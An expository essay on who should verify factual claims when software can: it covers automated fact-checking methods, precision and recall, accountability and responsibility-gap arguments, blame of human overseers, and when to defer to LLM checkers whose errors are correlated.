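# Who should check whether a claim is true: human responsibility for verification when software can do it

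## What checking a claim involves and who can answer for it

Verification, or fact-checking, means finding evidence for or against a claim and judging whether the claim is true. A claim here is any statement that can be true or false and for which someone could look for evidence. Magazines verify claims before they print them, and peer reviewers verify at least some of the claims in the scientific manuscripts they read. Separate organisations, such as PolitiFact in the United States, publish verdicts on what politicians have already said. Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos note in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) that a professional can take several hours or even days to check one claim, and that by some counts fewer than half of published articles are checked.

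Software can now do much of this work. An automated checker flags claims as wrong or unsupported, or gives a verdict on them, without a person doing the search. Most recent checkers use large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models also create more to check, because they sometimes produce hallucinations, which are false content, such as an invented source, written in the same confident prose as everything else. Doing the check, deciding what to do with the result and answering for a mistake are separate jobs. One person need not do all three, and whether people should keep a job for themselves depends on which one it is.

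### The steps of a check

Guo and colleagues describe a sequence in which the checker picks out a claim, looks for evidence, reaches a verdict and writes a justification. Somebody then has to decide whether to print the sentence, soften it, cut it or hold the whole article, a step their framework does not cover.

Even choosing which claim to check takes judgement. "I woke up at 7 am today" is a factual statement, but nobody can collect evidence on it. "Cubist art is beautiful" is an opinion, and "Water is wet" can be checked but isn't worth the effort. A claim that over six million Americans had COVID-19 in January is worth checking because evidence exists and the public would want to know. People disagree about which claims deserve a check, and their choices can be biased. Guo and colleagues cite research in which journalists saw less need to verify stories that came from men.

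Reaching a verdict can be harder than finding the numbers. In a presidential debate in September 2020, Donald Trump claimed to have brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs and said Barack Obama and Joe Biden had brought back "nothing". PolitiFact found a gain of about 450,000 under Trump before the pandemic, and a gain of 916,000 under Obama and Biden from the start of the recovery from the Great Recession. It rated the claim false. The second figure depends on the starting date, and PolitiFact had to argue that the start of the recovery was the fairest choice if Trump's pandemic losses were also excluded.

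Guo and colleagues prefer that software label claims "supported" or "refuted" rather than "true" or "false". A program that compares a claim with a set of documents often does not assess the documents themselves, so it can report only whether the claim agrees with them.

### How software performs the steps

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, a Microsoft Research system that handles the first step. Claimify splits a text into sentences and uses a language model to remove unverifiable content. If a sentence is ambiguous and the surrounding text doesn't resolve it, as when it's unclear who "they" are in "They will update the policy next year", Claimify extracts no claim from it. It breaks the remaining sentences into claims that can stand alone, since one sentence can hold several. For example, "California and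 New York implemented a plastic bag ban" could be right about one state and wrong about the other.

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also introduce errors. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a sentence saying that John Smith, a guest on a podcast about electric vehicles, defends government regulation. If this is reduced to "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker may find evidence that Smith opposes regulation of health care and wrongly mark the original sentence as false.

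The next step is to search for evidence. *OpenFC* (2026), a checker that searches the web, instructs its language model to look for evidence on both sides, prefer credible and clearly dated sources, and stop once it has enough for a justified decision. The possible outcomes are that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, fails to resolve it, or conflicts. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) copies human practice more closely by giving the software written guides to the skills of professional fact-checkers, including a four-tier ranking of sources by reliability and a compulsory search for counter-evidence.

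A checker can fail at one step and do well at another. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested a system that searched again whenever the first results were inconclusive. It still did far better when the researchers gave it the right evidence than when it had to find the evidence itself. Some fact-checking software doesn't search for evidence at all. *Show Me the Work* (2025) cites an analysis that found only 31% of research papers aiming to automate fact-checking included a method for retrieving evidence.

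### Three checks on a cited source

When a claim comes with a citation, a checker can start with the cited source. An existence check establishes that the source exists, a quotation check that the quoted words appear in it, and a support check that it bears out the claim.

In an invented example, a magazine states that a nap after lunch improves office workers' memory, and cites a 2019 journal article in which participants who napped "recalled a third more words" than the others. The article is in the library catalogue, so the citation passes the existence check. The quoted words appear on its fourth page, so it passes the quotation check. But the participants were four-year-olds at a nursery school, so the article provides no evidence about office workers and the citation fails the support check.

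Citations in court filings can fail in different ways. In 2023 a New York judge sanctioned two attorneys over court cases that ChatGPT had invented. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) reproduces a subtler error from another filing, which attributes the words "The duty to supervise is nondelegable" to *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*. The case is real and correctly cited, but the opinion does not contain the quotation.

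The best-known example of a source cited for a claim it doesn't support is probably a short letter from 1980, which Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*. The letter reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotic drugs and had no history of addiction. Other works have cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. A 2017 analysis found that fewer than a fifth of the citations mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients.

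A cited paper may support only part of a claim. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) counts a citation as a major error if the paper is unrelated to the claim or contradicts it, and as a minor error if the paper supports something weaker or narrower. Careful writers make minor errors too. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes software that blocked publication of a document until every quantitative claim in it matched a verbatim quotation from its source. Five of the fifteen claims in the first draft failed. One contradicted its source and four went further than the evidence, although the writer, who had set up the software, had read the papers and had no deadline. Fifteen claims by one writer are far too few to establish a general error rate.

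Database lookups catch most invented court cases. Checking whether a source supports a claim is much harder to automate. In Verma's tests, language models up to GPT-5.4 caught at least 93% of citations that pointed to the wrong case, but only 37 to 61% of citations in court opinions that pointed to the wrong page of the right case. The models tended to accept any page on the right topic. Some checkers also read very little of the source. *ScientistOne* (2026), a system for automated research, looks up a citation in the bibliography and then has a language model judge whether the abstract of the cited work supports the claim. In the napping example, that would help only if the abstract gave the children's age.

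### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of a checker's flags that are real errors, and recall is the share of real errors that it flags. Suppose four of an article's ten claims are false, and a checker flags five claims, three of them false. Its precision is 3/5, or 60%, and its recall is 3/4, or 75%. Somebody loses time on the two false alarms, and the missed error reaches the reader.

Either number can be high while the other is low. Flagging all ten claims gives perfect recall but 40% precision, and flagging only one false claim gives perfect precision but 25% recall. Precision also depends on the share of claims that are false. The checker in the example wrongly flagged two of the six true claims, a false-positive rate of one third. At the same rates, in a more careful article with 100 claims and still only four false ones, it would flag three real errors and 32 true claims,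 and its precision would fall to 3/35, or about 9%.

Recall is difficult to measure because someone has to know which errors the checker missed. Researchers use claims that people have already judged, or plant errors themselves, as Verma did by altering citations in real legal documents. A person who reviews the flags can throw out the false alarms, but must also read what the software passed to find the errors it missed.

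Precision has a second meaning in this field. *FActScore* (2023) splits a text into single facts and calculates the share that a chosen source supports. A biography with 20 facts, 15 of them supported, scores 0.75. This "factual precision" measures the text rather than the quality of a checker, and a writer can raise it by stating fewer facts.

### Who checks, who decides, who answers

Magazines divided these jobs among people long before language models existed. *The State of Fact-Checking in Science Journalism* (Borel, 2018) describes a "magazine model" in which the fact-checker takes no part in reporting or shaping the story. The checker compares the text line by line with the writer's source material and sometimes interviews people again. The writer and editor may have spent months on the story and be too close to it to see its faults.

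Suppose a writer reports that a town's water contains twice the legal limit of lead. The fact-checker asks for the laboratory report and finds that the figure comes from a single tap. The editor decides whether to rewrite the sentence, wait for more samples or print it as it stands. If the magazine prints the figure and it is wrong, the writer and the editor will have to explain the error, but the water company's lawyers will write to the publisher, even though the publisher did no checking and may never have seen the report.

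At newspapers, the journalist is mostly responsible for a story's accuracy, while editors challenge doubtful claims and copy editors may check names and figures. In Borel's survey, 34% of outlets assigned checking to designated fact-checkers and 15% to copy editors. The rest left it to some combination of journalists and editors.

In peer review, the division of responsibility is much less clear. Authors are responsible for what they cite, but when Fang and colleagues examined the reviewer guidelines of six large computing conferences, they found none that explained how to assess whether an individual citation supports its claim. One reviewer they interviewed saw checking the literature as mainly the authors' job. If an author expects the reviewers to catch mistakes and the reviewers trust the author, a cited source can go unread.

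Answering for a claim can mean being accountable or being liable for it. Whoever is accountable must give reasons for the claim, and must correct it and bear the consequences if it is wrong. Whoever is liable has a legal duty to pay or be punished for a wrong claim, whether or not they checked it. Usage varies, and *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) treats liability as part of accountability. The distinction is worth keeping because either can occur without the other.

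The political scientist Mark Bovens gives the most widely used account of accountability, which *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) sets out in steps. An actor owes an explanation to a "forum", such as an oversight committee or a professional body. The actor informs the forum of its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and consequences may follow. A historian who misreads a letter may have to answer to colleagues in this way without having broken any law, and a company can pay damages for a statement that none of its staff can explain. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, point out that people who did not directly cause a harm may still be designated to answer for it because they have the money, can give the explanation or hold a senior post.

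### The main positions

Views on how to share these jobs between people and software fall roughly into four.

| Position | Who checks | Who decides | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People must check everything they put their name to | The person who signs | The same person | The same person |
| People must decide, but software may search | Software and people | A person | Usually the person who decides |
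| Software may check if someone stays liable | Software | A person or software | A person or organisation, by law |
| Software should replace human checking where it is measurably better | Software, for those claims | Software, for those claims | Left open |

The argument for the first position is that people who sign a text vouch for it, and nobody can vouch for what they have not examined. This position is hard to follow in practice. The average paper at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, cited about 15 works in the 1980s and more than 80 in 2024. When Fang and colleagues surveyed 203 reviewers, 178 named lack of time as an obstacle to verifying citations.

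Many people who check claims for a living lean towards the second. One reviewer told Fang and colleagues that after delegating everything to AI, "I don't think I can take responsibility as a reviewer anymore". Stremlau, Mota and Gonzalez (2026) argue in *The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society* that AI cannot easily reproduce human fact-checkers' judgement, knowledge of context and public accountability. They also describe a proposal, based on interviews with 29 fact-checkers, to combine AI tools and notes by ordinary users with professional review. The weak point is that the person may see only the claims that software has flagged, and so make no decision about the others.

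Magazine publishing offers a precedent for the third position, since the law can hold a publisher responsible for other people's work. Supporters expect the threat of damages to make an organisation choose its software carefully and test it. That threat is weak when a false claim injures nobody in particular. For example, a wrong date in a history book or an overstated finding in a literature review will rarely lead to a lawsuit.

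Supporters of the fourth position compare software with what people actually do, which is often to check a few claims and trust the rest. By that standard, even a checker with modest recall can be an improvement. But the argument holds only for the kind of claim tested, and a program that beats people at existence checks may still be worse than them at support checks. The argument also leaves open who answers for the remaining errors, so a person can hold both the third and fourth positions.

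People can leave more of the checking to software for some claims than for others. In the survey by Fang and colleagues, reviewers chose one of five levels of AI autonomy for each type of citation, from verifying the citation entirely themselves to leaving verification entirely to AI. They wanted less AI autonomy for citations about methods, theory and criticism of earlier work than for background citations. Fewer than one in twenty of the researchers invited completed the survey, so other reviewers' preferences may differ.

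## The argument that accountability requires a person

Many people who want to keep verification in human hands argue from accountability. The argument runs as follows:

1. A published claim needs someone who can give reasons for it, correct it and face a sanction if it is wrong.
2. Software cannot do all of this.
3. So a person or an organisation must be accountable for the claim.
4. So a person must check the claim.

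Philosophers of assertion, the act of stating something as true, give a reason to accept the starting point. Charles Peirce thought that anyone who asserts something takes responsibility for its truth. In Robert Brandom's account, a speaker must justify an assertion if challenged, and listeners may repeat it and refer any challenger back to the speaker. Timothy Williamson's stricter rule is that people must assert only what they know. Customers can reasonably rely on a web page's statement that a ladder holds 150 kilograms, and on any of these accounts somebody owes them an answer if the ladder breaks.

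Software can do part of what the argument requires. It can print reasons for a claim and replace a wrong figure on a web page. But Lotz and Wenzel (2026) point out in *Research with AI Agents* that the explanations language models generate don't reliably reflect how an output came about. Sanctions are a clearer obstacle. A program has no money, licence or reputation to lose, so a fine or a ban falls on whoever owns or uses it. A person or an organisation must therefore be accountable. That doesn't yet mean anyone must check the claim, because an organisation can answer for a sentence that none of its staff has read.

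### The missing premise

The conclusion needs a further premise, that nobody can answer for what they have not checked. Lotz and Wenzel, writing for pathologists, come close to this premise when they say that only people who are able to check can bear responsibility. But being able to check is a weaker condition than having checked, and in ordinary work people often don't check what they could.

A magazine editor, for example, can answer for a claim she hasn't checked. She usually hasn't listened to the interview tapes, because the fact-checker did, but if a reader complains, she can ask the checker which document supports the sentence, explain it to the reader and print a correction if necessary. For that she needs access to the checker's evidence and a good reason to trust the checker. If the checker had never opened the documents, and she had never looked into how he worked, she would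 have little to tell the reader.

An engineer who reports the strain on a bridge relies on a gauge, and nobody measures the strain again by hand. A defender of the premise could reply that the editor only passed the job to another person, who did check, but couldn't say the same of the engineer. Lotz and Wenzel give the example of a laboratory analyser, which staff validate against reference standards and then use without re-checking it each time. This works only if the task stays the same and the validation samples represent it. A program that compares the weight in a product description with the weight on the manufacturer's data sheet nearly meets both conditions. An AI agent that researches a different question every time does not, and Lotz and Wenzel regard validating such agents as an open problem.

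The premise is therefore false as it stands. A more defensible version is that people can answer for a claim only if they have checked it or have good reason to trust whoever or whatever did. An editor who installs an automated checker without finding out what it misses would still be at fault, but one who has tested it on similar claims might not be.

### Software that nobody fully controls

A different argument for human checking is based on control. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that it is unjust to hold people responsible for what they cannot control, and that machines that learn are slipping out of everyone's control. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from its manual what it will do, so the operator is responsible for normal operation and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine behaves differently.

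Matthias imagines a Mars rover that learns from experience which terrain it can cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the rover acted partly on what it had learned after landing. Nobody had enough control over the decision to deserve the blame, and Matthias calls such cases a responsibility gap.

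Matthias rejects having a person check every output as a way to close the gap. Another of his examples is software that looks for cancer cells in biopsy images, intended for places without a senior pathologist. If every such place had an expert to confirm the diagnoses, nobody would need the software. He also thinks society cannot do without learning machines, so he leaves the gap for lawmakers and moral practice to deal with.

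Matthias's argument is less convincing for published claims than for rovers, because a publisher can hold a sentence back. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out that a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows the outcome is random and cannot blame the coin. Someone who lets software approve sentences unread has similarly chosen a method that will sometimes fail. Matthias allows that a manufacturer of self-adjusting lifts may be responsible for selling them without a proper warning, even if it could not have predicted a particular fault.

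### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where it expresses the principle that people, not computers, should control decisions to use lethal force and be morally responsible for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that such control requires more than a person's presence. Someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on is "in the loop", but may have too little information or too few options to control the outcome. They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

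To meet the tracking condition, a system must respond to the moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The idea draws on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. For example, one image program seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. For an automated checker, the equivalent test is whether it would have rejected the claim had the claim been false. The language models in Verma's legal tests would often fail this test because they tended to accept any page on the right topic.

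The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose a software company knows that its checker reads only the abstracts of cited papers, but considers any errors the publisher's responsibility. The publisher accepts the blame for errors, but believes that the checker reads whole papers. Each has only half of the required understanding, so nobody meets the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it.

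Neither condition requires a person to approve each output. In principle, commanders could keep control of a weapon without deciding on every attack, although Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders today understand such weapons well enough. In another of their examples, a pilot must make sure before a flight that the aircraft's systems will let him do his duty, or have others inspect them. He must rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them has failed, responsibility for an accident can trace back to that person. By the same reasoning, an editor should find out in advance what a checker can and cannot catch, and its designers should make that possible. How reliable the checker must be depends on its purpose and is left to judgement.

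### Blame without control

Making a person responsible can be unfair if they have little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to people who take the blame when an automated system fails, protecting the system's reputation.

Newspapers blamed human error for the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators had shut off pumps that should have stayed on, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which misleadingly stayed full. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with the pipe whose blockage began the accident.

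Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board, after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning came back. American news reports focused on the pilots' failure to understand what was happening.

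Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software had misclassified the pedestrian, and Uber's system disabled the car's built-in safety features during autonomous driving. But within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver, whose job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency, might face charges.

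Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. The manufacturer took the blame when a software fault in the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Investigators had spent months on the case before it became public, and the technicians could detect the fault only through patients' complaints of pain. A few famous accidents cannot show how often the wrong person is blamed, but the conditions Elish describes are easy to recreate in publishing. A reviewer who must approve hundreds of AI-written sentences an hour didn't choose the software, the quota or the time allowed. If a false sentence gets through, the company can still say a person checked it.

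Rules that require human oversight can make this worse, according to Green (2021), who surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He finds that the policies expect people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, although research on how people work with automated advice suggests that they often cannot. He also finds that the policies help agencies justify using faulty algorithms, because a human overseer makes them look safe. When such an algorithm causes harm, the agency and the software vendor can shift the blame to the front-line employee who was supposed to step in.

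Green would put the burden on institutions instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The justification would then need democratic public review and approval. A magazine or a shop has no obvious equivalent of democratic approval, but it can still produce the evidence, for instance by mixing known false claims in with the ones its reviewers normally check and counting how many they catch.

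### When there is too much to read

People cannot comply with a duty to check every claim if there are more claims than anyone can read, so they either ignore the duty or check superficially. Lotz and Wenzel say that people should critically read everything AI produces, but concede that there is hardly time for it.

A hypothetical online shop uses a language model to write 10,000 product statements a day, such as "oven-safe to 220°C" or "contains no nuts", and 200 of them are false. If a person needs five minutes to compare a statement with the manufacturer's documents, checking them all would take about 119 people working seven hours a day. The shop has four reviewers. If they had to approve every statement, the shop's records would show that a person had checked each one, but the reviewers would have only about ten seconds per statement, which is enough to notice a spelling mistake but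 not to open a data sheet.

One answer is to publish less. The four reviewers can properly check 336 statements in a day, and the company could publish only those that pass. Someone could then give reasons for every statement on the site. But this would leave out the other 9,664 statements, of which about 9,470 are true and might have helped a customer. Leaving out that many may be acceptable for statements about the dosage of a medicine, but it seems excessive for the colour of a lampshade.

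The company could recover some of the loss by reusing its checks. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose writing down the reasoning patterns that AI systems rely on, so that people can check each one, record who endorsed it and use it again. In the shop, one confirmed fact about a type of steel might support statements about thirty different pans. Reusing checks would not help with facts about a single product, and the software could still apply a confirmed fact to the wrong pan.

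The company could also publish all 10,000 statements and have its reviewers check a random sample of 336. On an average day they would find about seven of the 200 false statements, and the other 193 would stay on the site. In return, the company would learn how often its software is wrong. After five days the reviewers would have checked 1,680 statements, enough to estimate an error rate of 2% to within about 0.7 percentage points. The company could then switch the software off if the rate rose.

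Random sampling is bad at catching rare and dangerous errors. If one statement a day wrongly says that a food contains no nuts, the sample has only about a 3% chance of including it, and on average a month would pass before a reviewer saw such an error. Checking every allergy statement and sampling the rest would be safer. If there are 200 allergy statements a day, checking them would take 1,000 of the reviewers' 1,680 minutes and leave time for 136 others.

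Even a careful sample doesn't give a reason to believe any particular statement outside it. Matthias similarly argues that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best doesn't rule out errors or settle who is responsible for one. A customer who has had an allergic reaction will not accept a low error rate as an answer. The rate is relevant to a different complaint, that the company was careless to use the software at all.

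A third possibility is to replace the duty to check with strict liability. The company would have to pay for the harm its false statements cause, whether or not it had been careless, and could choose how to prevent errors. A court would not need to ask how long a reviewer had spent on a statement. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note, strict liability requires only fairly simple causal control, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. The company could therefore owe damages for an error that nobody there could have foreseen. Matthias would object that this is unjust, but the company chose to run the system and profits from it.

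Suppose a false allergy statement costs the company $50,000 on average, other false statements cost $20 each, or about $4,000 a day in total, and a reviewer costs $200 a day. The company has a strong reason to check all 200 allergy statements by hand, which costs less than $500 a day. It would not check the other 9,800 by hand, because that would cost more than $23,000 a day. But it would gain from an automated checker that cost $500 a day and caught three quarters of the errors in them, as long as withdrawing true statements by mistake didn't cost too much. Strict liability would lead this company to use people for some statements and software for others.

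This depends on injured customers claiming compensation. If only one in twenty did, the ordinary errors would cost the company about $200 a day, and the $500 checker would no longer be worth buying, although customers would lose as much as before. Legislators who wanted accountability as well as compensation could also require the company to record the source of each statement, answer complaints and correct errors by a deadline. The company could do all three without having a person check each statement before publication.

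## When to judge a claim oneself and when to defer to software

A reader who will never be held responsible for a claim may still want to know whether it is true. She can look for the evidence herself, or defer to a person or program better placed to judge. Philosophers debated this choice long before software could check claims, mostly using doctors and scientists as their examples of experts.

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) defends deferring to experts. He believes that smoking causes lung cancer, although he has no evidence of his own, because he has good reason to think that other people have done the necessary research. He considers this belief rational, since nobody has the time or talent to gather evidence for everything they believe. In his view, people who insisted on doing so would have cruder and less reliable beliefs than people who trusted the right experts.

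Researchers depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, who picked 47 events of the kind they wanted from about 300,000 candidates. Many of them could not have explained how the team arrived at a given number in the paper, and no single person could have done the experiment.

Hardwig's argument has limits. A chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. A layperson may also refuse to defer if the expert is biased or dishonest, and when experts disagree she may have to suspend judgement. An automated checker that retrieves documents and compares them with the claim can end the chain in evidence that people can inspect, while a language model that answers from its training alone cannot.

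The argument is also stronger for some checks than for others. Most readers cannot judge whether a statistical method supports a medical claim, so they have good reason to defer. But anyone can open a document and look for a quotation, so the only reason to defer on that check is to save time.

### Goldman's tests applied to software

Hardwig calls the layperson's trust in an expert blind. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) thinks a novice can often do better than blind trust, even when two experts disagree and she cannot settle the question herself. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

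A novice usually cannot assess the premises of a technical argument, but she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other has no reply. Goldman accepts this as a sign of expertise. He is warier of quick, smooth answers, because a well-coached witness can give those too. A language model's fluency is almost no evidence that its verdict is right, since it writes fluent reasons for wrong verdicts as easily as for right ones. Checking software can give the novice better evidence by quoting a passage she can find and understand, but she is then doing part of the check herself.

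Credentials count because other experts have judged the person who holds them. The nearest equivalent for software is a score from an independent tester. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one language model to grade others. The grader marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistake, so it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. A score can therefore serve as a credential only if the tester has the correct answers from another source.

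To show how interests can affect conclusions, Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports paid for by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those paid for by drug companies. Although a program has no career to protect, its maker has a financial interest in selling it, and a buyer can at least ask who paid for the accuracy tests. Biases that a program has picked up from its training data are much harder for an outsider to see, so most automated checkers only partly pass a test for interests and biases.

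Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that someone who doesn't know the subject can sometimes tell whether an expert was right, because a question only experts can settle today may become easy later. Few people can now work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see.

Software is unusually well suited to this test because a tester can quickly give it thousands of old claims whose truth people have since established, which nobody could do with a doctor. But a good record applies only to the same software and the same kind of claim. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) asked three small language models to accept or reject claims by majority vote, without any sources. The panel accepted only 1.3% of false claims that contradicted themselves, but about 43% of false claims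 that contained altered numbers.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman and his successors, goes further and argues for giving up the attempt to show how novices can choose between conflicting experts. This objection has less force for software with a published test record, because the novice doesn't have to assemble the record herself. She still has to trust the testers, though, which adds another link to Hardwig's chain.

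### When a second opinion adds nothing

The remaining test is whether a second checker agrees. Agreement is a reason to trust a verdict more only if the second checker would not simply repeat the first one's mistakes. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true, but the copies will agree even if the story is wrong. Goldman makes the same point with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, and with a rumour that a person hears from four people who all got it from the same source.

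Suppose two checkers each miss 20 of every 100 false claims. If their misses are independent, the second checker catches 16 of the 20 that the first missed, and 4 get past both. But if they tend to miss the same claims, the second might catch only 5 of those 20, and 15 get past both. The second checker's overall miss rate is the same in both cases, because in the second case it misses only 5 of the 80 claims that the first caught.

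According to Goldman, when one person already believes a claim, a second believer adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. The guru's follower fails this condition because he always agrees. A follower who agreed 80% of the time would also fail if that rate were the same for true and false claims.

Overlap between the checkers' misses greatly affects how far a reader can trust the claims they pass. If 200 of 1,000 claims are false and each checker passes 90% of the true ones, independently of the other, the first checker passes 720 true claims and 40 false ones, so about 5.3% of what it passes is false. If an editor prints only claims that pass both checkers, that share falls to 1.2% (8 of 656) with independent misses, but only to 4.4% (30 of 678) with the overlapping misses. In both cases, the second checker also blocks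 72 true claims that the first one passed.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Kim and his co-authors measured how often language models make the same mistakes. They compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they had chosen the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. In a second collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so replacing two checkers with more accurate ones may make them less independent.

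Buying a second checker from another company may achieve little. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) compared 26 pairs of models with different training lineages and 10 pairs with the same lineage. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 43.9% of the time if their lineages differed and 42.0% of the time if they shared one.

Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer will attract many people as well as many models, but that doesn't help anyone who relies on a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them, but no one could tell from the vote which model that was.

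Zhou and Lin's panel judged factual claims, which is closer to fact-checking than answering exam questions is. The researchers had changed a number in some of the claims. Of those that a stronger model could tell were false, all three judges accepted the same 15.9%, about three times the rate expected if their errors were independent. When the same judges had a trusted reference text for each claim, no false claim was accepted by all three.

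That is a best case, because the researchers had chosen references that settled the claims. In another test, on scientific claims, they had the judges re-examine every claim they had first accepted, this time with results from a crude search tool. The share of false claims accepted fell from 21% to about 2%, but the share of true claims accepted also fell, from about 60% to about 30%.

Asking the same model again provides little independent confirmation of a claim, but it can help a little. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave a model 300 claims together with evidence that professional fact-checkers had collected. When asked once about each claim, the model was right on 186. When asked five times, with the passages in a different order each time, its majority verdict was right on 196. Voting could remove errors that depended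 on the order of the passages, but not errors that the model made in every order.

The researchers also tried a more elaborate procedure in which some roles proposed quotations for and against a claim and an auditor judged them. Using an auditor from a different model family did not make the verdicts more independent of the original judge. In an earlier test with one model in every role, the procedure gave 22 wrong verdicts, all on claims that a single judge had also got wrong.

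Other results are more encouraging. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement between independently trained models can indicate the right answer to reasoning problems better than software trained to grade each step, but explains that this depends on the models making different errors. *Theoria* (2026) compared three checkers of reasoning, one that examines a solution as a series of rewriting steps and two that judge it as a whole. At least one checker made an error on 15 problems, but all three did so on only 2, and their majority verdict was more precise than any checker alone. Fifteen problems are too few to settle much, but together with Zhou and Lin's results, they suggest that anyone who wants an independent second opinion should prioritize a different method or different evidence over a different brand of software.

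People can lose their independence in the same way. Suppose three reviewers read an AI summary of the napping study instead of the study itself. If the summary leaves out that the participants were four-year-olds, all three may accept the citation, and their three approvals give the editor no more evidence than one would. If such summaries hide the fault in 15% of bad citations, adding reviewers who read only the summary will not reliably bring the misses below 15%.

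Reviewers who don't use AI are not fully independent either. Goldman points out that people in the same field have often learned from the same third person. But he doesn't require complete independence. Someone who starts from another person's view can still add evidence by looking hard for objections. A reviewer who reads the summary and then opens the paper therefore adds more than one who stops at the summary.

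### Letting an authority replace one's own judgement

If an automated checker has an excellent record on a kind of claim, a reader could weigh its verdict against her own impression or set that impression aside. Linda Zagzebski defends the second course for human authorities in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She argues that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons, not be added to them, provided the person has conscientiously judged that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out herself. Michael Huemer argues, more provocatively, that ordinary people should not even try to assess the evidence on disputed public questions.

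A calculation shows the appeal of deferring to software. Suppose the checker is right about 90 of 100 claims and the reader about 70, with independent errors. They disagree on 34 claims, and the checker is right about 27 of those while the reader is right about the other 7. If she follows her own view whenever they disagree, she is right about only 70 claims, as she would be without the checker. She does better than the checker only if most of the claims on which she overrules it are among those 7.

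A person may sometimes overrule the checking software. Jennifer Lackey objects to Zagzebski that people who have set their own reasons aside have no way to notice when an authority says something outrageous. She would treat experts as advisers, whose word people weigh with everything else they know. A shopper who reads that a glass dish is safe at 2,200°C should not believe it, even if the checker that passed the statement has an excellent record. But the objection supports overruling the checker only when the error is glaring, not on a hunch.

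Zagzebski's view also requires the authority to be reliable about the claim at hand, which is hard to judge when software performs unevenly. The language models in Verma's tests were much better at catching citations to the wrong case than at checking page numbers. A lawyer who knew only how well they did on the first task might defer to them on the second too.

Philosophers can also dispute whether software can be an authority at all. Goldman defines an expert as someone with a large store of true beliefs in a field and the skill to answer new questions in it. If software has no beliefs, it cannot be an expert in that sense. *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* discusses a different kind of definition, which identifies experts solely by their social function. If that function is to give novices reliable answers, the definition does not exclude software. Someone who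 thinks that giving testimony means vouching for what one says will still regard the checker as an instrument, like a thermometer. She can trust it, but she must base that trust on its record, since it has no sincerity or good faith.

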